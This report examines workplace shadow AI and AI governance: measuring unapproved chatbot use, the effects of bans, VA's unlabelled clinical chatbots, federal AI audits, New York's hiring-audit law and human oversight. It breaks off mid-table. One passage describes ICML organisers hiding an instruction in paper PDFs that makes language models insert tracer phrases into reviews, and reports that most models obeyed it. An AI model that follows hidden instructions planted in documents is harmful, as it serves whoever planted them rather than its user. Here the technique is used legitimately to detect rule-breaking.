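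An employer who believes that none of his staff use unapproved AI is therefore probably wrong, but he couldn't work out from any survey here what share of their uses he is missing.

### Network records and text detectors

Employers can also monitor traffic on their own computers. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Many of the operators ran software that records visits to public chatbots or raises an alarm when sensitive data leaves the network. One had more than 1,300 alarms in a month. Another found from its logs that staff were uploading many documents to ChatGPT.

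Network records do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they cover only the employer's devices and connections. An employee at home can use her own phone, and one interviewee pointed out that staff can photograph a screen. Website records also miss AI features inside approved software, which several interviewees said suppliers had switched on without asking. The 1,300 alarms are hard to interpret too, because a few dozen people could have set off all of them and some may have been harmless. Managers often knew that staff were using a chatbot but not what they were using it for.

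A text detector looks for traces of AI use in the finished document. Pangram, a company that sells one, describes a version that splits a document into segments, labels each as human or AI-written, and reports the AI-written share. Researchers can use such a tool to examine years of old documents without the writers' cooperation, and can test how often it wrongly flags human writing by running it on documents from before ChatGPT.

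In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale used a detector to look for AI-generated text in abstracts and reviewers' comments from ten AACR journals. The detector wrongly flagged only 4 of 12,908 reviewers' comments from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. At that rate, it would have flagged about two of the 7,211 comments from 2024 by mistake, but it flagged 348, or 4.8%. It also found AI-generated text in 23% of that year's abstracts.

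The low error rate applies to text that people wrote without a chatbot. An employer cannot infer from it how the detector treats a paragraph that someone wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish, and Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish full generation from translation and editing. Many uses also leave no AI-written text to detect. The detector would miss a reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a paper and then writes the comments herself, and the doctor who asks which patient should have the last bed.

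### The trap at a machine-learning conference

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest, were able to compare several methods. The conference received 24,661 papers and relied on nearly 18,000 reviewers. Organisers banned some reviewers from using large language models at all and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. Reviewers who insisted on the permissive policy got it, so everyone under the ban had agreed to accept it.

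Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers then tested compliance:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF file, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in any review it wrote.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every hit in case the reviewer had merely noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

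The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases is below 1 in 10 billion. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000. They caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 (1.5%) of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers involved.

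The trap caught only careless use, because it required a reviewer to give the PDF to a language model, the model to follow the hidden instruction, and the reviewer to leave both phrases in the text. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time. Correcting for a 20% failure rate would raise the detected share only from 1.5% to about 1.9%. But nobody knows how many reviewers gave a model their own notes instead of the PDF, rewrote the output, or removed the instruction, which was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

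*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports an anonymous survey of reviewers, conducted after they had submitted their reviews. Several of the researchers had also organised the conference. Of the 732 respondents who said they were under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram's detector, which classified only about half of those written under the ban as human-written.

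| Method | What it counted under the ban | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% | Misses anyone who edits the output or does not upload the PDF |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admit any use | 22.5% | Rule-breakers may not reply or may not admit it |
| Text detector | Reviews not classed as human-written | About half | May treat polished human writing as AI-written |

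About 7% of the conference's reviewers answered the survey. Winners of the top award for good reviewing made up 41% of respondents but only 25% of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues adjusted for this and got 23.3%, almost the same result. No such adjustment can correct for people who ignored the survey because they had broken the rule. The detector probably errs in the other direction, overstating how many reviews a model wrote. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human-written reviews as AI-written after a language model had polished them. Polishing also broke the ban, but it was a much smaller breach than letting a model write the review.

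The reviewers under the permissive policy provide a rough check on the survey. Among them, 91.5% reported using a language model, and the same hidden phrases appeared in about 2.9% of their reviews. The trap therefore flagged reviews under the ban about half as often as permitted ones, although reported use under the ban was only a quarter as high. Those who broke the ban may have been more careless about copying, or more of them may have broken it than admitted it, which would fit the detector's results. In either case, the trap missed most of the use, and an organisation that relied on it alone would have greatly underestimated how many people ignored the rule.

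### What the bans changed

ICML also provides the best evidence on whether a ban reduces use, because the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy. They took reviewers who had said they would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one, then put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram's detector. It found signs of AI writing in 51.8% of reviews under the ban and 64.6% of those under the permissive policy, so the share was about a fifth lower under the ban.

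The policies were assigned at random, and the gap is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, so the ban very probably caused the difference. This contradicts the claim that bans do nothing, but about half of the reviews under the ban still showed signs of AI, which suggests that it did not end the practice.

The result has some limits. The study compared the ban with restricted permission, and a ban might reduce use more where reviewers had been free to use AI in any way. Reviewers who would accept either policy presumably cared less about using AI than those who insisted on it. The trap was also public knowledge, so some reviewers may have obeyed the ban for fear of losing their own papers. The detector checks only the finished text. If the ban led some reviewers to stop pasting AI text but keep asking chatbots what a paper meant, part of the apparent reduction would be a shift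 to less visible use.

The survey suggests that many people follow rules simply because they are rules. Of the reviewers who had not used a language model and explained why, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. Those who had broken the rules often blamed heavy workloads, lack of time or uncertainty about what was allowed. Uncertainty may help explain why 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for feedback to put in the review. This rate was higher than under the complete ban, though the two groups are not strictly comparable because many keen users had chosen the permissive policy. Staff in an office that allows AI "for drafting only" might be similarly unsure what is allowed.

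The policy had almost no measurable effect on review outcomes. Among the randomly assigned papers, reviewers gave nearly the same average scores under either policy, and the conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the other policy. This does not show that the AI use was harmless, because two sets of reviews can have similar averages but contain different mistakes.

The AACR's experience is less encouraging for supporters of bans. Its journals prohibited reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. According to Evanko and Di Natale, the number of reviews with detected AI text then fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of the year. They describe the drop as more than 50%, but their counts give 26%, and a fall of 12 could easily be chance with numbers this small. Detections then resumed their steady rise and averaged 87 a quarter in 2024, well above the level before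 the ban.

Without a comparison group, nobody can say how high the figure would have gone without the journals' ban. ChatGPT was new and its use was growing quickly everywhere, so the ban may have slowed the growth without stopping it. But the ban did not bring use back to its earlier level.

### Whether blocked use moves to personal phones

When an employer blocks ChatGPT on office computers, employees can switch to phones that the employer cannot monitor. The conference did not have this problem because reviewers generally used their own computers under either policy. Butler writes that outright bans tend to push use further out of view, and HCAMag quotes an Okta executive who agrees, but neither source gives a measurement.

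The Australian interviews explain why staff might make the effort. Managers at 26 of the 27 operators said their staff used unapproved AI, and one guessed that 80% or 90% of people did. They described employees who wanted to save time on reports and emails, could get a free chatbot within minutes, and had heard senior leaders praise experiments with AI. Slow purchasing and old systems added to the pressure. One organisation planned its spending in five-year cycles, and another had 1980s databases that made it hard to combine information. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found little sign that staff acted out of malice.

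Most of these organisations preferred monitoring public chatbots to blocking them all, but all of the organisations blocked the Chinese system DeepSeek on government advice. Several managers feared that a wider ban would move use to personal devices, where they could neither see it nor talk to staff about it. These were senior people's opinions about their own organisations, and the researchers did not check them against what employees did.

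The one operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. The ban may have worked, but managers would also have seen no shadow AI if staff had switched to using it on their phones. The agency that denied using outside face recognition systems was also sincere, as far as anyone knows. Managers at other operators had missed fairly elaborate projects, including AI systems that employees had built to search documents. Their organisation found out only when the employees wanted to share these systems with colleagues.

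A ban can both reduce use and hide some of what remains, though people who argue over its effect also assume that only one can happen. Suppose that 3,000 of the hypothetical hospital's 4,000 monthly uses outside the rule are on hospital computers and 1,000 are on private phones. The hospital then blocks public chatbots on its computers. If staff give up 60% of the blocked uses and move the rest to their phones, the numbers change as follows.

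| | On hospital computers | On private phones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| After the block | 0 | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The block has reduced these uses by 45% but more than doubled the number the hospital cannot see. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on whether anyone was reading the network records beforehand. If nobody was, the 3,000 uses were already unmonitored, and the hospital has lost only the chance to start monitoring them. If a security team was following up the risky ones, the hospital has lost useful oversight.

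The 40% in this example is invented, but both sides of the argument need a real figure. A block reduces total use if staff abandon any of the blocked uses, and it increases use on phones if they move any there. Estimating the figure would require records from the employer's network and a measure of what staff do on their own devices, before and after a block. None of the studies here collected both kinds of data. The ICML experiment cannot provide the estimate because its detector did not depend on which device a reviewer used.

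### Managers who know and approve

Some bans may fail because nobody means to enforce them. In the Cybernews survey, three-quarters of those using unapproved tools had shared possibly sensitive information with them. Of these employees, 57% said their direct managers knew they used the tools and supported it, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Among executives and senior managers, 93% used unapproved tools themselves. In BlackFog's survey, 21% of employees thought their employer would ignore the use of unapproved tools as long as they finished their work on time.

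These are employees' accounts of what their managers think, and employees who admit sharing customer data have a reason to say their managers approve. Still, the accounts fit the Australian interviews, where some organisations tolerated public chatbots until they could afford an approved one. Where managers tolerate such use, the policy is not an effective limit in Davis's sense, so continued use is little evidence of what would happen if managers enforced the policy.

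Such use is also less hidden than the term "shadow AI" suggests. A nurse's line manager may know that she consults ChatGPT and have the authority to stop her, but he probably does not know what she asked this morning or whether she included a patient's name. The organisation's security staff may not know that she uses it, and a survey of senior managers could miss a practice that everyone on the ward considers normal.

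### Supplying an approved tool

Many employers hope to reduce shadow AI by giving staff an approved chatbot. This was a leading strategy among the Australian operators, many of which had introduced Microsoft's Copilot. One manager said that if an organisation does not give people tools, "they'll find a way to get the tools". BlackFog's survey gives this some support, since 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their company provided no approved option.

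But that question concerned what employees find acceptable, not what they do once they have an approved tool. In the Australian interviews, managers said staff had often become used to public chatbots before the approved tool arrived and kept using them afterwards, especially if the approved tool did less. The Journal of Accountancy reports that 52% of employees in the Cybernews survey had employers who provided approved tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the internal ones their employer had approved.

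None of these sources measured the same workforce before and after it received an approved tool. Comparing employers that have one with employers that don't would be a poor substitute, because a company whose staff are already keen on AI is probably more likely to buy one. An employer with many offices could get a better answer by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of them first and comparing visits to public chatbots between the two groups. It would also have to survey staff anonymously about chatbot use on their phones.

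An organization should count unapproved uses as well as their share of the total. If the hypothetical hospital introduced a better chatbot and approved uses rose from 6,000 to 16,000 a month while unapproved uses stayed at 4,000, the unapproved share would fall from 40% to 20%. The hospital could report that it had halved the share of shadow AI, although staff were pasting as many patients' records into public chatbots as before.

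## Do risk labels reach general-purpose tools?

When staff switch from a public chatbot to an approved one, their employer can monitor what they ask. But in US federal agencies, the heavier duties apply only to uses the agency has labelled high-impact. A program that does one job is easy to label, but a chatbot does whatever its users ask, so the agency has to decide whether to label the chatbot, some of the tasks people give it, or neither. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals are the best-documented example of how this can go wrong.

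### One job, two labels

VA has been piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the note for the medical record. VA labelled the scribe high-impact and applied the minimum practices that federal policy requires. It also gave staff two general-purpose chatbots, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. VA labelled neither chatbot high-impact, so it did not apply those practices to them.

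In June 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General reported that staff were using the chatbots for much the same work as the scribe. The best evidence came from an app that two employees built for sharing prompts, the instructions that users type into a chatbot. The inspectors classed 79 of the app's 135 prompts (59%) as clinical. Of these clinical prompts, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 were for summaries and 6 had another purpose.

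These figures show that staff wrote prompts for clinical work, but not how often anyone used them. People are also more likely to share a template they use every week than a question they asked once, so the prompts in the app probably overrepresent note-writing and underrepresent one-off questions. Those questions, such as which of two patients should have the last bed, may matter more to the patient than a note does.

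VA could not measure how widely staff used the chatbots in clinical work, so the inspectors relied on activity in staff discussion channels. Over 90 days, 10,997 people were active in the channel about VA GPT, but some of them may never have used it for a patient. VA also could not identify the records that a chatbot had helped to write.

The inspectors then searched the system where VA staff report medical errors and near misses, and they found no mention of AI. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. Its form did not list AI as a possible cause. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a manager might file a report under what happened to the patient, without identifying the chatbot's part.

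Finding no mention of AI in the incident reports is reassuring only if people would have mentioned it when it was involved. If AI contributed to 100 of the reported incidents, and each report had a 1% chance of containing a mention of it, the chance of finding none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a 10% chance per report, it would be about 1 in 38,000. The AI lead's account suggests that the true rate was low, so the search is weak evidence about how many incidents involved AI. The inspectors looked for any mention of AI, including the scribe, so this weakness in reporting was not limited to the two unlabelled chatbots.

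The inspector general documented a risk to patients but did not identify anyone harmed by a chatbot's error. The inspectors relied on published research into AI-written notes for the likelihood of errors. But if a patient had been harmed, VA would have struggled to find them, with no marks on the notes and no category on the form.

### The leaders' defence

VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors called the analogy "flawed" because a search engine finds links to websites, while a chatbot combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as a record entry drafted from an appointment transcript. A doctor can see who wrote a linked page, but a sentence in a drafted note may have no source. The comparison was also odd because neither chatbot could search the web at the time of the review, although VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can.

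The leaders' stronger argument was practical. They told the inspectors that they had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and nobody could test a chatbot on everything clinicians might ask. But 73 of the 79 clinical prompts were for notes or summaries. VA could have tested the chatbots on those two tasks, and it was already applying safeguards to the scribe, which did one of them.

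After the inspector general's first warning, in January 2026, a VA official said clinicians use AI only "as a support tool" and staff always make the decisions about care, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. But under the federal definition, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The official's defence also doesn't explain why the chatbots and the scribe have different labels, since clinicians who use the scribe make the decisions about care too.

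The inspectors similarly said their own use of Copilot Chat was not high-impact, because their teams do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions. Their claim is easier to believe than the official's because they described their prompts and checks. But they were still classifying their own use, as VA's leaders had done. If they were right, the same chatbot can be high-impact on a ward but not in an auditor's office, so no single label for the product would suit both.

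VA was generally willing to use the high-impact label. Nextgov reports that VA labelled 215 of the 367 uses in its 2025 inventory (59%) high-impact. The inventory also had a category for uses that federal policy presumes to be high-impact but that VA had decided were not. VA listed nothing there, which suggests that it never formally exempted clinical uses of the chatbots. It may have judged the chatbots as office software without considering how clinicians used them.

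### What VA agreed to do

The January warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Its AI work depended on an informal collaboration between two small teams, one with three staff. The teams had not coordinated with the patient safety centre before giving clinicians the chatbots.

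VA's AI leaders responded by adding someone from the centre to a committee that assesses AI. The centre had asked in 2025 for an AI option on the incident form, but VA shares the reporting system with the Defense Health Agency, and the request had produced no formal decision. The centre now plans to have the option added in an upcoming update and to teach staff when to use it.

The June report made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs VA's hospitals:

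1. Review how staff use the chatbots, define which clinical uses are permissible, and set out who oversees them and how VA will reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether VA should adapt the safeguards on high-impact tools such as the scribe for chatbots in clinical work.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient-safety programmes, and train staff to identify and report incidents.

The Under Secretary agreed with the first recommendation "in principle" and with the other two outright, and gave a target date of April 2027 for all three. A VA Office of Inspector General summary page lists all three as open. VA could fully carry out the recommendation on safeguards and still decide against the label, because the recommendation is only to evaluate the question.

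April 2027 is a year after the federal deadline for high-impact uses. If VA had labelled clinical use of the chatbots high-impact, it would have had to test and assess that use by the deadline, get a waiver or stop it. Without the label, staff could keep using the chatbots while a working group writes the guidance.

### Labelled uses and unfinished duties

Nobody at VA applied the label to the chatbots. In 2026, other auditors found agencies that had listed an AI use, and in some cases labelled it, but had not done what the rules then required.

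The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had 82 AI uses in operation on its 2024 inventory. An inspection by the department's Office of Inspector General, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), found that 73 of them started without the required security authorisation. Of the nine with an authorisation, two lacked the required documents in the department's tracking system, which leaves seven uses, or about 9% of the total, with both. Several uses can run on one system, so the 73 uses may involve fewer than 73 unapproved systems.

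The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and asked for the reviews that would have determined whether they were. The department's information office had not performed or documented any. The inspectors did not say that all eight were high-impact, and because they chose the eight by judgement, the result cannot give a failure rate for the other 74. But it shows that a use can appear on a published inventory without anyone recording a decision about its risk.

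USDA did better on requirements it could meet at headquarters. It had appointed a chief AI officer, written a compliance plan, released a strategy and published its inventory. But it had missed the deadlines for updating its internal policies, writing a policy on generative AI and applying the minimum practices to high-impact uses. An outsider who read the strategy and the inventory could easily have thought the department had its AI use under control. The inspectors blamed a process that put adopting AI ahead of security and governance.

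USDA's AI inventory could not be verified. USDA compiles it by asking the people in charge of each AI use to report that use once a year. USDA OIG warned that relying on self-reporting creates "a false sense of security" and can contribute to shadow AI. A manager who does not realise that new software contains AI will not report it.

At the IRS, the five AI uses the inspector general examined already had the high-impact label. Two impact assessments were missing, and four of the five uses had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Program managers and data scientists said they had checked the quality of the data. They may well have done so, but nobody can repeat or challenge those checks without a record of them.

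All five uses draw on the same data warehouse, and ExecutiveGov reports that the warehouse's internal web page advises users not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions. These systems help choose the agency's workload, which looks like an operational decision. The IRS says that in July 2026 it put in place a standard process for evaluating data quality. Its managers also said that, as of that month, the Treasury Department had not told them how to implement the federal memorandum, which OMB had issued fifteen months earlier.

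GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in the IRS inventory in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development. A journalist or a taxpayers' group could therefore have checked the risk labels on fewer than half of them. This problem is separate from the missing assessments, because the agency's own auditors can read the unpublished entries.

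The Department of Defense has a different set of rules, six "responsible AI" tenets in place since 2021, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. For a review published in October 2026, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one military AI project each, including tools that identify targets on the battlefield. Four respondents said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

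Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed to the tenets' weak legal standing. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she told KJZZ, rather than a department instruction. Still, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that all ten respondents had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Some projects were at an early stage, the survey dates from summer 2025, and GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how widespread the problems are.

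The department also had few people to help its projects follow the tenets. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten posts by February 2026, when officials knew of 378 AI projects and thought the true number was higher. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that a council for sharing advice across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. The division's staff told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept them from organising the council's meetings.

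| Body | What the auditors examined | State of the label | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA | Two chatbots in clinical use | Not labelled high-impact | The minimum practices, and any way to find AI-written notes |
| USDA | 82 listed uses, with a closer look at eight | No documented decision on the eight | Security authorisation for 73 of the 82 |
| IRS | Five deployed uses | All labelled high-impact | Impact assessments for two, testing documents for four |
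| Department of Defense | Ten projects | GAO tested the department's own tenets instead | Requirements aligned with the tenets for four, certainty about monitoring for three |

### New York City's hiring law

Private employers face a similar test in New York City. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that Local Law 144 has required employers since 5 July 2023 to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias. They work for a company that has built software to help employers comply.

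The law covers "any computational process" based on AI, machine learning or statistics that an employer uses to classify or recommend people for jobs, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category, and the result must be public:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most-selected category

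If a tool recommends 30 of 100 male applicants and 24 of 100 female applicants, the ratio for women is 24% ÷ 30%, or 0.8. This ratio measures only differences between groups, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 even though it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count by Groves and colleagues, who found only nineteen audits linked to the law in its first six months. New York has far more large employers than that, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them use such tools. Some may not use any, while others may have ignored the law or concluded that it did not cover them.

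An employer has to decide that last question before it hires an auditor. The Brennan Center blamed the shortage of audits on the law's version of the principal-basis test. A company whose recruiters look at a tool's ranking and then make their own choice can easily argue that the tool does not decide anything. An outsider who finds no published audit cannot tell whether the company reached that conclusion, broke the law or never bought a tool. At VA, by contrast, inspectors could interview the leaders and read the prompts.

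Chatbots make the problem harder. Suppose a recruiter pastes forty applications into a chatbot and asks which ten people to interview. This seems to fall within the law's broad wording, because the chatbot is recommending people for a job. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that the city's rules require auditors to use historical data from the employer's own use of the tool or, in some circumstances, from other employers' use. The recruiter may have kept no record of whom the chatbot left out, and the employer may never have collected data on the applicants' race or gender.

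Even with complete records, forty applicants are too few for a reliable audit. If the chatbot picked 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio for women would be 0.67, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance. Pooling data from other employers would give larger numbers, but it would combine recruiters who asked the chatbot different questions and so got different answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A law can therefore cover a chatbot even when an auditor has very little evidence to examine.

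### Missed labels and neglected duties

People are left without protection when an agency fails to label a use of AI as high-impact, and also when it neglects the duties that come with the label, but the two failures need different fixes. VA's patients would be better protected if certain clinical uses of a chatbot were labeled high-impact. The IRS's five uses already had that label, so the agency needed to finish the paperwork or suspend the systems until it was done.

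Suppose a health department has 100 uses of AI that could seriously affect patients. It gives 60 of them a risk label and carries out the required duties for 36 of those. The number of protected uses would rise to 60 if the department either completed the duties for every labelled use or labelled all 100 and still completed 60% of the work. But if its staff can complete only 36 assessments a year, labelling the other 40 would not increase the number of protected uses that year, and the completion rate would fall from 60% to 36%. The extra labels would only let the department choose the 36 most dangerous uses from all 100.

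When a team has three people, as at VA and the Pentagon, limited staff time is likely to matter more than how a definition is worded. Applying risk labels to more tools without adding assessors could mostly lengthen the list of overdue assessments. That list would still have some value, since an auditor or a legislator could see what the agency had left undone.

The audits cannot show whether missed labels or neglected duties are more common, because neglected duties are much easier to find. An auditor can check for neglected duties by asking for the documents on each labelled use, but to find a missed label she has to learn what people do with tools that are listed as harmless or not listed at all. VA's inspectors were able to do this partly because two employees had built an app where their colleagues posted prompts. Most organisations have no such app, so the fact that there are few similar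 findings elsewhere is weak evidence that other agencies label their chatbots correctly.

### Labelling the task instead of the tool

The federal definition already applies to uses, not products. VA could therefore label the task of drafting a clinical note high-impact and apply the same duties whether a clinician uses the scribe, VA GPT or a program VA has yet to buy. Those duties would not apply to shortening a letter, even in the same chatbot. Labelling the whole chatbot high-impact would be simpler, but it would impose testing and appeals procedures on thousands of harmless requests.

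In a hospital, labelling by task might work like this:

1. A committee lists the clinical tasks for which staff may use a chatbot and the ones it forbids.
2. For each permitted task, clinicians test a few standard prompts on old cases where they have already agreed what a good answer contains.
3. Staff open the chatbot from the patient's record and choose a task, and the software loads the tested prompt.
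4. The finished note carries a mark that identifies the task, the prompt and the version of the chatbot.
5. If someone reports an error, investigators can find the other notes that staff produced in the same way.

VA has promised parts of this. Its response to the inspectors describes quality checks for "specified applications" of generative AI, with performance assessments before deployment, training for each use and technical controls to enforce the guidance. Its response on the scribe's safeguards, however, refers to a regularly updated list of tools. VA would repeat the original mistake with such a list unless it also specified which tasks each tool may perform.

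Testing would be a large job if every clinician wrote her own prompts. The inspectors noted research showing that a prompt's wording plays a critical part in errors. VA would need 112 tests to try the app's 56 note-writing prompts on both chatbots, but only ten to try five standard prompts. It would have to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changed the software. Copilot Chat, for example, gained web search after the inspectors had examined it. An assessment from before such a change might no longer describe how the chatbot answers, so VA would have to record the version as well as the task.

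A user may also change tasks within a conversation. A doctor might ask a chatbot to summarise a patient's history, then ask which drug to try next. She chose "summary" from the menu, but her second question concerns treatment, which is on the federal list of presumed high-impact uses. Software could try to sort each message by task, and auditors could sample conversations to see how often the task changes. If the hospital relies on the doctor to change the label herself, it will have much the same weakness as USDA's inventory. A busy user has good reason to pick the category with the fewest extra steps.

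A hospital can avoid some of this by marking the text when it enters the patient's record. It could require staff to state whether AI drafted the note, as California now requires police to do on their reports. The requirement would apply to any chatbot, including one on a private phone, though in that case the hospital would depend on staff to answer honestly. The mark would not cover advice that leaves no text in the record, such as an answer about who should have the last bed.

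VA's plan also includes penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI. These may discourage dangerous shortcuts, but they could weaken the reporting that VA wants to improve. If a nurse used a chatbot for a forbidden task and a patient was injured, the nurse would have good reason to leave the chatbot out of the incident report. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety incidents. VA could follow their advice by keeping incident reports separate from discipline, except perhaps in cases of deliberate harm.

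Some duties, such as security approval, should still apply to the tool itself. A software purchase is also a convenient time to ask questions, and USDA has promised a checklist for every IT purchase, with the chief AI officer approving or rejecting each one. This should catch a new chatbot, but it would miss a clerk's new use for an existing one, because nothing is bought. It could also miss AI that a supplier adds to software the department already owns, though USDA planned to look for AI in systems that already had a security authorisation.

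None of these auditors examined an organisation that had labelled its chatbot uses by task, so nobody knows how often staff would choose the right label or how much testing would cost. The nearest example is the VA inspectors' own use of Copilot Chat. But they were trained reviewers preparing a report over several months, and a doctor with a full waiting room may check a draft less carefully.

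## Can the user's own review replace monitoring?

Many rules let an organisation use AI as long as a person reads the output before anyone acts on it, but they rarely require anyone to find out how many errors that person catches. VA relied on this kind of review when it said that staff always make the decisions about care. This review can replace monitoring only if users catch nearly every serious error.

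### Green's survey of human oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents from around the world that call for human oversight of public bodies' algorithms. They include laws, bills, official guidance, and papers about risk scores that US courts and child welfare staff use. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

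Green first finds that the evidence does not support these policies. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. London police testing live face recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. US judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people who would have been released under the scores. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced over-reliance but did not end it.

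His second finding is that the policies let an agency answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, although the chief and the suppliers had chosen the system.

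Green thinks better training and design can only partly solve the problem. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. This argument is strong for a risk score, since nobody can check now whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. It is weaker for a chatbot's summary, because the reader can compare it with the original document if she has time.

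One study Green cites favours human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child neglect and abuse, and a 2020 evaluation found that staff were able to override many of its errors. According to the county's documents, staff who override the score must give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval. Green does not say whether this requirement applied during the evaluation. If it did, the best result for human review comes from staff whose overrides were checked by a supervisor.

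Green's remedy is to make the institution prove that its oversight works before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. An agency would proceed as follows:

1. It asks whether the use is one that no safeguard could make acceptable. Green puts police face recognition in this group.
2. It assesses how much individual judgement the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone.
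3. It tests people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it.
4. It plans how to monitor staff afterwards, for example by recording when they overrule the algorithm and checking for racial disparities.
5. It publishes its case, and cannot start until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council votes on surveillance technology.

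The third step is the most original, since in 2022 Green found no policy that required an agency to test people and algorithm together before deployment. He wants regulators to assume that human oversight fails until the agency shows that it works. A hospital could not test everything staff might ask a chatbot, but it could test a few common tasks this way, such as drafting notes.

Later work accepts much of this criticism but has not shown that the problem is solved. Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a signature on a form cannot demonstrate. They also distinguish three increasingly difficult jobs: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and AI judgement to get a better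 result than either alone. Many policies ask for the second or third without saying so. However, Gaube and colleagues have not tested whether organisations that follow their framework for organising oversight catch more errors.

### Recruiters and bankers who could overrule the AI

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a sum-solving task and a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

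Some participants chose alone. Others saw grades from one of two AI systems and could ignore the grades. The "fair" system did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" one used both, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

| Group | Participants | Whom they favoured, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Women and Germans |
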